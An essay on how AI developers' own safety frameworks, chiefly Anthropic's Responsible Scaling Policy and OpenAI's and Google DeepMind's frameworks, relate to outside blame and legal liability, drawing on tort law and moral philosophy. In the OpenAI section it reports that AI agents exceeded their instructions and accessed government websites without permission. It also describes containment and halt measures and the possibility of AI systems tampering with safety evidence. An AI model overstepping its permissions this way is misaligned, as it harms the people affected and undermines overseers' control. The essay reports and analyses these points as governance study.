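# AI developers' own safety duties and the standards by which others may blame them or hold them liable

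## Two ways to judge a developer's safety conduct

An AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models and releases them for other people to use. A frontier developer is one whose models are among the most capable. Before each release, the company has to decide how long to test the model, which dangers to test for, what safeguards to add and whether to release it at all. Two standards apply to those choices. The self-set standard is what the developer has decided or promised to do for safety, whether or not any law requires it. The external standard is what people outside the company use to criticise the developer, penalise it or hold it liable. A developer can meet one standard while failing the other. For example, it can break a demanding promise and still take more care than the law requires. It can also keep all its promises and still be careless, because it promised very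 little.

In the past few years, frontier developers have begun to publish their own standards in safety frameworks, which set out what precautions different model capabilities require and who decides. Lawmakers then built on these frameworks. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier companies to publish a framework and follow it, and the European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI puts similar duties on companies that sign it, as Gallagher explains in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. A regulator can therefore now act against a company for breaking rules that the company wrote for itself.

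It can also come up in court. People who say that an AI model injured them have sued developers, and so have plaintiffs with no injury of their own. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (Neely, 2026) points out that they accuse the company of misleading consumers about how safe ChatGPT was, which is a different charge from calling the model dangerous. A month later four campaign groups filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups rely partly on the companies' own admissions that the technology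 could someday destroy humanity. Both suits use the developers' own words as part of the case against them, though no court had tested the allegations in either suit when it was filed.

### The question inside and the question outside

People who work for an AI developer ask what they should do. For example, a safety lead with ten days left before a planned launch wants to know whether to ask for more time. Outsiders ask what they may blame the developer or hold it liable for.

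T. M. Scanlon draws a similar distinction in his book *Moral Dimensions*, which Lillehammer (2010) reviews in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*. He separates the deliberative question of whether an action is permissible from the critical question of whether the person who acted took the right considerations into account, and in the right way. If someone breaks a promise out of selfishness, on Scanlon's account the act is normally wrong because of the promise, and the selfishness is a separate fault in how the person decided. A developer's critics also ask about reasons, such as whether it cut its testing to beat a competitor or because the tests had stopped finding anything. Unlike Scanlon's critic, they also ask who should pay for the damage, and a company can owe money for harm it caused even if it had no bad reasons.

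The people who ask the inside question share an employer and, roughly, a goal, while outsiders have no common employer or goal. Injured people want compensation, and courts decide whether they get it. Regulators enforce rules, auditors check particular claims, rivals compare the company's practice with their own, and the public decides whom to trust. Employees are hard to place because they help answer the inside question but may also be the only people able to tell outsiders that management ignored the answer. Not all outsiders want more caution. In September 2026, four paying users brought a proposed class action over an alleged slowdown in AI, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026).

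The two groups also know different things. A developer knows what it tested, what it found and what it skipped. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four considerations for choosing between safety rules made in advance and lawsuits after an accident. The first is the difference in knowledge between public authorities and the private parties who create the risk. That difference is probably large for frontier AI. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, expect regulators to have less information and technical competence than the companies.

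Testing time is a good example of how little information outsiders may have when judging a developer's safety conduct. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving safety testers days, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One current tester called this reckless, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. A reader of that story learns how long testers had and what one of them thought, but the company is far better placed to know whether they did less work or much the same work faster.

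Outsiders who judge a company after the event know what happened next, which the company could not. In principle they should set that knowledge aside. Jurors in a negligence case have to judge whether conduct was reasonable at the time, and *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* warns, based on psychological research, that jurors who know the outcome will find this very difficult. A well-known experiment in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) shows how much knowing the outcome can matter. Participants received evidence about a city, a river and the chance of a flood. One group considered it as if at an administrative hearing, before any flood, and decided whether the city should take a precaution. Two other groups considered parallel evidence as if at a trial, after the flood had damaged someone's property, and decided whether the city should have taken the precaution. For one of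 these trial groups, the researchers altered the procedure to weaken the effect of hindsight.

Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* reports a study in which participants considered whether to hire people to tend a bridge through the winter as a precaution against flooding. Of those judging in advance, 24% favoured the precaution, compared with 56.9% of those judging after a flood. The second group also thought the flood had been more likely in the first place. Jurors in a case against an AI developer would hear experts argue about a much less familiar risk, but it is hard to see why that would weaken the effect of hindsight.

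Timing only partly separates the two questions, though. Legislatures can set safety standards, and regulators can fine a company for ignoring them, before anyone is harmed. The campaign groups in San Francisco cite past cyberattacks, but the catastrophe they most want a court to prevent has not happened.

The two kinds of judgement also lead to different actions. A developer judging its own conduct decides what to do, such as delay the launch, hire more testers or ship, while outsiders respond to a decision the developer made. Their mildest response is to judge that the company acted wrongly. Blame goes further, because it means holding the wrong against the one who did it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) illustrates the difference with a criminal's accomplice, who can recognise that the crime is wrong and still admire the partner's skill in carrying it out. Stronger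 responses than blame, such as fines, damages and court orders, take the company's money or restrict what it can do.

This is one reason a good answer to the inside question can be a poor answer to the outside one. A careful company might aim for more testing than it thinks necessary, to leave a margin for bad luck and its own mistakes. If it then uses up some of that margin, people inside have reason to worry, but people outside do not necessarily have reason to punish it.

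### The legal vocabulary

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or bear a penalty, with or without fault. In cases that concern AI developers, much of it depends on negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care that one owed to others. The standard of care is the level of caution that negligence law requires. An article in Lawfare gives the usual version as what a "reasonably prudent person" would have done, which a jury ordinarily decides. Neither definition mentions the defendant's own rules, and much of the dispute about AI developers is over how much those rules should count.

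Strict liability does not depend on proof of carelessness. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the standard examples of keeping wild animals and storing explosives in a populated area, where the keeper pays for the harm however careful they were. People often describe product liability, a seller's or maker's liability for harm done by a defective product, as strict, but in practice it mixes strict rules with rules that closely resemble negligence. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, reports growing support during 2026 for holding AI companies strictly liable, along with worries that this might not work and might discourage companies from releasing open-source models. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, some US senators of both parties want both users and makers of advanced models to face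 criminal as well as civil liability for their misuse.

Third-party audits and safe harbours also link a company's internal conduct to how outsiders treat it. In a third-party audit, an independent body examines a developer's safety claims or practices. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, began something close to this at Anthropic in October 2026. Its staff work with the company's hardware and internal tools, and Neely notes that Anthropic can require certain redactions but cannot veto what METR publishes. A safe harbour protects a company from some legal claims if it meets stated conditions, such as following a safety practice that a public body has approved.

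Finally, separation is the proposal that a developer's self-set standard and the external standard should not substitute for each other. A court would not treat a broken company rule as a broken law, and a company would not adopt the legal minimum as its own goal.

A self-set standard is also narrower than a developer's view of what the industry should do. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes between plans it expects to carry out whatever other companies do and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not commit to following alone. Only the plans belong to its self-set standard, and Anthropic says it expects to carry them out but does not promise to.

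### One case in four versions

Suppose a developer has a rule that every new model must go through 21 days of safety testing before release. Its peers test for 10 days. After the developer releases a model, a user does serious harm with it. The case has four versions.

| Version | The developer's rule on release day | Days of testing | Did it keep its rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 days | 21 | Yes |
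| B | 21 days | 14 | No |
| C | None | 14 | It had none to keep |
| D | 14 days, cut from 21 a week before release | 14 | Yes |

In every version, the developer tested for longer than its peers. Version A shows that 21 days of testing can miss a danger. In the other three versions, nobody knows whether another week of testing would have found the danger.

Real companies have done things that resemble versions B and D, with lower stakes or less clear facts. Anthropic (2023) has kept a public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy since it issued the first version. In October 2024 it disclosed in the log that it had finished its latest round of model evaluations three days after the policy's three-month interval ended. It said the delay had made the evaluations better, judged the risk minimal, and lengthened the interval to six months. This is version B on a small scale, followed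 by a change of rule, and outsiders know about it because the company disclosed it.

The closest case to version D came in May 2025, when Anthropic amended a footnote so that one of its security standards no longer required protection against "sophisticated insiders" who might steal a model. Eight days later it announced that it was putting that standard into effect. Anthropic described the amendment as minor. Critics objected to a company weakening a standard just before it had to meet it, and they could not tell from outside how many employees the new exclusion covered or whether the company would have met the old wording. Gallagher, who writes from the perspective of a campaign group that tracks these policies, sorts several developers' alleged failures into evading the rules, ignoring them and changing them. The developer ignores the rules in version B and changes them in version D, though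 in D it broke no rule that was in force.

It is hard to say whether the developers in versions B and C deserve the same judgement. Both tested for 14 days. Assume that they ran the same tests on the same model, released it on the same day and saw the same user do the same harm. The only difference is that B had a rule and broke it, while C never had one.

B and C gave the people the user hurt the same protection, which is some reason to say yes. But B had at some point thought 21 days worthwhile, and if it had published the rule, other people may have relied on it. However, if B is judged more harshly for that reason, a company about to draft its first testing rule will notice that C was judged less harshly because it had written nothing down.

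## What safety frameworks commit a developer to

Outsiders need to know what a developer committed to do before they can fairly accuse it of breaking its own standard. Anyone could check the 21-day rule in the invented case by counting days, but real safety frameworks contain few rules like that. Most of their requirements depend on the company's judgement about its own models.

### How a framework works

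A framework starts with a capability threshold, which is something dangerous a model might be able to do, such as helping a person with an ordinary science degree make a biological weapon. The company runs evaluations to find out whether a model has reached the threshold. If it has, the company must take certain precautions, such as filtering out dangerous requests or guarding the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Someone decides whether the evidence and precautions are good enough, and someone has the power to change the framework.

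The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". It commits OpenAI not to deploy a model that reaches High until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The leadership can therefore overrule its safety advisers without breaking the framework.

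Evaluations often fail to give a clear answer. By February 2026, Anthropic had found that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, which was also inconclusive. Stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway. A less cautious company could have used the same results to justify carrying on, and outsiders would have struggled to show that it had broken a rule.

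At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the safety framework, which the officer is in charge of carrying out. The board approves the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and help choose its board. Anthropic has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, but it does not have to give advance notice.

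### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risks below acceptable levels. Under that commitment, Anthropic would have to delay training or deploying such a model until the safeguards were ready, whatever its competitors did.

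The promise had exceptions. The 2023 text let Anthropic loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was likely. Version 2 added a broader exception in a footnote. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and this put the world at serious risk, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because it would add little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

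Readers disagreed about how much of a promise this was. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* called Anthropic's presentation of the policy misleading, because the policy did not strictly require a pause and the commenter did not expect one. Others thought the meaning was plain, including a participant in a 2026 discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* who argued that it would be odd to read a promise to delay as applying only if other companies delayed too.

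Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, withdrew the general promise. Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It said that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not seem to make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

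Anthropic also had practical reasons. Governments had acted slowly, and the company's ambiguous test results gave it a weak case for asking them to do more. Some of the strictest precautions might be impossible for one company to take alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that found the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

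Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by citing the original aims of these frameworks. One aim was to give lawmakers something to copy. Karnofsky had hoped that voluntary practices would become a minimum for regulation if political support for reducing AI risk was strong, though they might be the best anyone could get if it was weak. Another aim was to build a shared understanding of which capabilities are dangerous and what to do about them. Karnofsky points out that a company's practice can influence policy even if its commitments are not ironclad.

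The framework can still be useful without the promise, but that does not help people who relied on the promise. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the change broke promises that many people had counted on when making important decisions. For example, someone who joined Anthropic because it had promised to pause would gain little from the argument that the policy also influenced legislators.

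GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies had followed Anthropic in adopting safety frameworks. On balance, GovAI would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make commitments it would not keep. However, it thinks that whether Anthropic's update does more good than harm will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

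GovAI's preference makes sense if Anthropic was going to break the promise anyway. But Anthropic acknowledged in the new policy that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, having to pause while careless rivals carried on. It also credited the old policy with pushing it to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic gave up a commitment that had worked so far, expecting it to become too hard to keep. That is more honest than waiting to break it, but it leaves the public with less protection.

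### What would count as breaking the policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on July 8 and was still current on December 2, when Anthropic last updated its policy page. It contains unconditional commitments, commitments that depend on competitors, and recommendations to the industry. It also requires Anthropic to publish goals in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap.

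| Kind of statement | Example | What would count as breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional commitment | Publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months | Going more than six months without publishing one |
| Commitment that depends on competitors | Delay a highly capable model, if clearly in the lead, until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Going ahead without the argument while still believing it has a significant lead |
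| Public goal | Find weaknesses in its own safeguards better than outside testers do, by January 1, 2027 | Missing the date would be a failure but not a breach; concealing the miss would be a breach |
| Recommendation to the industry | Make sure that even malicious employees with full access cannot use a model to cause a catastrophe | Nothing, though Anthropic has to discuss in its reports whether it thinks it meets the recommendation |

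Most of the unconditional commitments are about procedure. For example, Anthropic has to show its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, protect staff who report violations, and pay for a roughly annual outside check on whether it followed its procedures. A company could do all of this and still release a dangerous model. But at least one unconditional commitment covers the safeguards themselves. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, including filters at least as robust as its first ones.

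Anthropic's commitments that depend on competitors apply in three situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is ahead, it will delay as described in the table. If it has strong evidence that every frontier competitor can make a strong argument for safety, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If one competitor introduces a much better precaution that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so but will not necessarily delay.

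Anthropic's policy would not require it to delay if several companies were equally advanced and one of them was careless, because Anthropic would not be in the lead and could not say that every competitor had good safeguards. Yet outsiders would probably most want a company to hold back in that kind of race. Whether competition excuses a weaker commitment is a separate question.

### One row of the table, read across

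Each row of the main table in Anthropic's policy lists a capability threshold, the company's own plan and recommendations for the whole industry. The row on automated research is the most useful to follow, because Anthropic decided in November 2026 that it had met that threshold.

The left-hand column describes AI systems that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large research teams in fields where fast progress might threaten international security. For now, Anthropic looks only at AI research. It considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, probably in part because of automation.

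Doubling the pace means making two years' worth of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple over some period, so the effective scale of training grows 9-fold (3 × 3). At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in the same period. Anthropic compares the new pace both with the pace it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and likely that progress would accelerate further if the trend continued.

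The middle column lists what Anthropic says it will do itself. It will carry out ambitious security research, record all critical development work, and use AI to search the records for threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. It will systematically assess how its models tend to behave, partly by examining their internal workings. It will make its own testers better at finding ways round its safeguards than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to do the same. It will also publish reports on all of this and have at least one independent expert review them.

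On the right, the recommendation is that a developer should be able to make a strong argument for three conclusions:

- No user, even one working for a powerful state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights.
- Malicious insiders with full access get no significant help towards causing a catastrophe, which would probably mean restricting everyone up to the chief executive.
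- The models have no dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. The argument has to allow for the possibility that AI systems have tampered with the evidence.

The middle column lists work to do, and the right-hand column lists what a developer should be able to show. Anthropic could finish all the work, find that it still could not make any of the three arguments, and keep training and releasing models without breaking its policy, unless one of the commitments about competitors applied. Under the promise it withdrew in February, it would normally have had to wait if its safeguards were inadequate.

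The way Anthropic decided that it had met this threshold shows how much depends on its own judgement. In August 2026 it reported that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated from the private version of Anthropic's report that the factor was 1.97, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

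On November 10 Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations about future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. Both statements can be true, as Zinner points out, but Anthropic did not identify the future models in the filing or say when they would arrive. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether any of its promises to delay now apply, because those promises are about particular "highly capable" models that a company has developed or soon will.

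Anthropic then did more than the middle column requires. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on November 30 that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Since April, Anthropic's policy has explicitly left it free to pause even when no rule requires it. The weaker policy did not prevent this caution, but if none of Anthropic's commitments about competitors applies, the company could also end the pause at any time without breaking a rule.

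### Goals and risk reports

Anthropic sets its public goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) covers one goal from start to finish. In February 2026, the company set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all its bug-bounty participants combined. The deadline was January 1, 2027, and the company said it had moderate confidence of succeeding. It then built an automated system, compared it with bounty programmes that ran between April 20 and September 11, and declared the goal complete on October 6.

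Anthropic chose the goal, designed the test and graded the result, but the goal had a date and a comparison, so outsiders would have noticed if the company had said nothing. Another goal on the Roadmap is a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due on January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Anthropic says it will strive not to weaken a goal simply because it cannot reach it. This promise is soft, but it identifies one bad reason for changing a goal.

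Anthropic's Risk Reports cover the dangers of its models, the safeguards in place and the company's reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic has to keep to the safeguards it describes in a report or disclose noteworthy changes, usually in the next report. This commitment therefore lets it weaken a safeguard if it discloses the change, but it also has to "make a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk.

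Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer can normally approve the report themselves, but the board and the trust have to approve it when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other companies already create. This makes it harder for executives to use competitors as a reason to go ahead, though the policy does not rule it out.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

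OpenAI's framework has stayed closer to Anthropic's old model, in which reaching a threshold triggers a requirement. But since April 2025 it has also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

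In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The next month OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and, among other things, accessed government websites without permission. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar".

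The pause lasted from September 20 to October 1. It is hard to say what would have broken the promise about resuming, because OpenAI did not specify the safeguards in advance and judged its own confidence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) later gave more detail. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, the strongest models continually test the barriers that contain them, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before its public release.

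The same document introduces safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers already use them in aviation and nuclear power. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. However, it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft would be difficult. An outsider with access could test whether the halt order works in 35 seconds, but could not easily show that OpenAI had fallen short of an aspiration.

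Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Under the September 2025 version, the company reviews a safety case before it releases a model that has reached one. It also does this before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. In an earlier version, from February 2025, the company described its precautions as recommendations for the industry as a whole and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on what others did. When Anthropic retreated from acting alone a year later, it therefore departed less from industry practice than from its own past approach.

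Anthropic and OpenAI both keep their legal compliance documents separate from these frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the company's Preparedness Framework also covers practices beyond current legal requirements. Some commitments appear in neither kind of document. For example, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes several voluntary steps that Anthropic has taken and hopes to formalise over time. Until it does, outsiders have to work out the company's standard from essays and announcements as well as from its policy.

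### Grading the promises and the conduct

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, graded 12 companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). It used 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covering how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and how they organise responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Hardly any company had put a number on the risk it would tolerate or specified the capabilities at which it would pause development.

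These grades measure what the companies wrote, so a company could score badly and still behave carefully. The grading standards come from older industries that understand their hazards much better than AI developers understand theirs. The grades also predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework.

Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned eight commitments that companies had made to the US government from 2023 onwards into a detailed scoring guide, then searched for public evidence that 16 companies had kept them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

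A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence of security, not that the company had none. Companies have good reason to keep some security measures secret, so the figure for weights probably understates what they do. But a promise that a company may have kept in secret is not much more useful than a broken one to people who want to hold the company to its word. The study recommends that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

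### Can a company bind itself to a rule it can rewrite?

A week before release, the developer in version D cut its rule from 21 days to 14. It met its own standard if only the rule in force on release day counts. But then any company about to break a rule can avoid doing so by changing the rule first.

Thomas Hobbes thought that an obligation like this does not bind. He argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that a sovereign who can repeal the laws at will is not subject to them, because a person bound only to himself is not bound. The philosopher Marcus Singer made a similar argument in 1959 about duties to oneself. If I owe you a duty, you can release me from it, so if I owed one to myself, I could release myself whenever I liked.

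Most people at a company, however, cannot change its rules. The safety lead in version D had to plan for 21 days until the people in charge decided otherwise, and so did a manager who wanted to launch early. Anthropic hoped its first policy would work this way, by requiring teams to have safeguards in place before a launch. Such rules are much less binding on the executives who can propose changing them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy and also make the final judgement on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

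The developer may also owe the duty to people outside the company. If it promised the public 21 days of testing, it cannot, on the usual understanding of promises, release itself from that promise. Companies guard against this by saying in advance that they will revise their frameworks. Anthropic calls its policy a "living document", so its readers can hardly object to every revision. But someone who reads that a company tests for 21 days and will update its policy as it learns would not expect it to cut the testing short because a launch is near.

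Whether the developer in version D broke its commitment therefore depends largely on why it changed its rule. If it had found that the third week of tests only repeated the first two, it used its power to amend as readers would expect. If it simply wanted to launch on time, it broke the commitment people reasonably thought it had made, even though it followed the 14-day rule.

Anthropic's revision of its threshold for automated research on July 8, 2026 shows how outsiders might tell the difference. Under the revision, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. METR thinks it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15. On the dates alone, this looks like version D.

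But Anthropic explained that the threshold was meant to catch the start of runaway acceleration, not steady progress. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the revision among the changes since the previous report. Four months after the revision, the company announced that it had met the threshold, which it probably would not have done if it had changed the threshold to avoid meeting it. Outsiders can weigh this evidence because Anthropic publishes its changes and its reasons for them.

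A developer could make its rules harder to escape by applying each change only to models it has not yet begun to test. The developer in version D would then still have had to test this model for 21 days, and could have used the 14-day rule for the next one.

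## Wrongdoing, blame and the excuse of competition

When a developer breaks its own rule, outsiders still have to decide whether the act was wrong, whether the developer is to blame for it, whether a particular critic is entitled to blame the developer, and whether a penalty would be justified. The answers can differ. Competition could affect all four answers, because a developer may say that it cut its precautions only to keep up with rivals that take fewer.

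### Wrong acts and excuses

In version B of the invented case, the developer had a rule requiring 21 days of testing but released its model after 14. If it did so because criminals were exploiting a flaw in its previous model that the new one fixed, releasing early might have been right. If instead a contractor had falsely reported that the third week of tests was finished, the release was a mistake, but the developer is hardly to blame unless it had reason to distrust the contractor. Philosophers usually call the first defence a justification, because the developer denies that it acted wrongly. The second is an excuse, because the developer admits that the release was wrong but denies that it is fully to blame.

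*Freedom and Resentment* (Strawson, 1963) starts from the resentment people feel when someone injures them and the indignation they feel when someone injures others. Both rest on a demand that people show one another a reasonable degree of goodwill. If someone treads on another person's hand by accident while trying to help, it may hurt as much as if they had done it out of contempt, but the victim will not resent it in the same way.

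Strawson put "He didn't know" and "They left him no alternative" in the same group of pleas. Someone who accepts such a plea gives up resentment over one injury but still regards the other person as a responsible adult. The plea "He's only a child" instead gives people a reason to stop making the usual demands of him. A developer that pleads competition is saying its rivals left it no alternative. It still claims to be a responsible company, so outsiders can keep demanding goodwill from it. On Strawson's description, someone who makes this plea must also have acted reluctantly and for good enough reasons.

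Philosophers disagree about what blame adds to the judgement that someone acted wrongly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Zimmerman thinks that to blame someone is to judge that there is a "debit" in their moral ledger. As Mason explains in *Blame: Taking it Seriously* (2011), Scanlon thinks an action is blameworthy if it shows attitudes that damage the relations other people can have with the person who did it. In his view, to blame that person is to change one's relationship with them by adjusting one's attitudes and intentions accordingly.

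Many outsiders can respond to an AI company in the ways Scanlon's account describes. A research group that thinks the company misled the public can refuse to make new agreements with it, and a customer can stop relying on its assurances. Scanlon holds that even wrongdoers keep their basic moral rights, including the right to have others honour promises to them, so the research group would still have to keep its existing agreements. Mason objects that these responses are too weak for serious wrongs. In Mason's example, a man has abused a woman's daughter for years, and it seems inadequate to say that he loses only his victims' trust, their help with his projects and their pleasure in his successes. A family that had lost someone because a developer hid a known danger would probably also find cancelling a subscription inadequate.

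Gary Watson distinguished two meanings of responsibility, which Levy sets out in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*. An action is attributable to someone if it expresses who they are and what they value. They are accountable for it if others can fairly impose sanctions on them for it. A developer that drops a week of tests to beat a rival shows how it ranks safety against market share, so the choice is attributable to it. Whether a fine would be fair also depends on factors such as whether the developer had any warning.

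Penalizing a company might do good even if the company does not deserve blame. Fining every developer that skips tests might make all of them more careful, which is a reason to fine them but not evidence that a particular one is to blame. Mason compares inferring blame from the usefulness of a penalty to treating a falsehood as credible because it would be useful to believe it.

Still, blame can help people work out what was wrong. Kelly points out in *What Is an Excuse* that feeling insulted may prompt someone to understand better how another person has mistreated them. Similarly, people angry about a shortened testing period may first feel misled, and only then look up what the company had promised.

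### Who is entitled to blame

G. A. Cohen's *Casting the First Stone* (2006) began with an Israeli ambassador who had told the BBC that nothing could justify deliberately targeting innocent civilians. Cohen asked whether the ambassador was in a position to say this, leaving aside whether it was true. He thought critics could lose that position if they had done something similar or worse, or if they shared responsibility for the act, for example because they had left the other side no better way to pursue its grievances.

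A rival that tests for 10 days can hardly condemn the developer in version B for testing for 14. An investor who threatened to withdraw funding unless the model launched on time is also badly placed to criticize, because the threat helped cause the haste. But their criticism may still be true, and the people the user hurt can make it too. Someone who challenges a critic's standing can also face the same challenge. A later reply to Cohen, also called *Casting the first stone*, argues that Cohen wrote out of anger and had no standing to condemn Israel's condemnation.

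Duff's *Moral and Criminal Responsibility* distinguishes being answerable for an act from being liable for it, and argues that people who call someone to answer must be ready to hear the answer. Someone who criticises the developer in version B should therefore want to know why the third week of tests did not happen, though a developer that refuses to explain cannot reasonably complain that its critics did not listen.

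### Doing more than one owes

Fuller (1964), in *The Morality of Law*, distinguished a morality of duty from a morality of aspiration. Duty covers the basic requirements for living and working together, and people condemn those who violate them. Aspiration is the pursuit of excellence, and someone who falls short of it may disappoint others but has not necessarily wronged them. Fuller pictured a single scale with a pointer marking where duty ends and aspiration begins, and thought people would always argue about where to put the pointer.

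If developers owe only 10 days of testing, the developers in versions B and C both did more than their duty, and the developer in B fell short only of its own aspiration. But their peers' practice does not determine how much testing they owe, because the whole industry might test too little.

Doing more than one owes does not usually create a duty to continue. Someone who has given a tenth of their income to charity for years wrongs nobody by giving less next year. A volunteer in a lifeguard's chair is in a different position, because parents may let their children swim only when they see someone there. If the volunteer leaves without telling anyone, the children could be in more danger than if the chair had always been empty. A developer's extra tests resemble the volunteer's presence when other people rely on the tests and reduce their own precautions, as when a hospital skips its own checks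 on the model.

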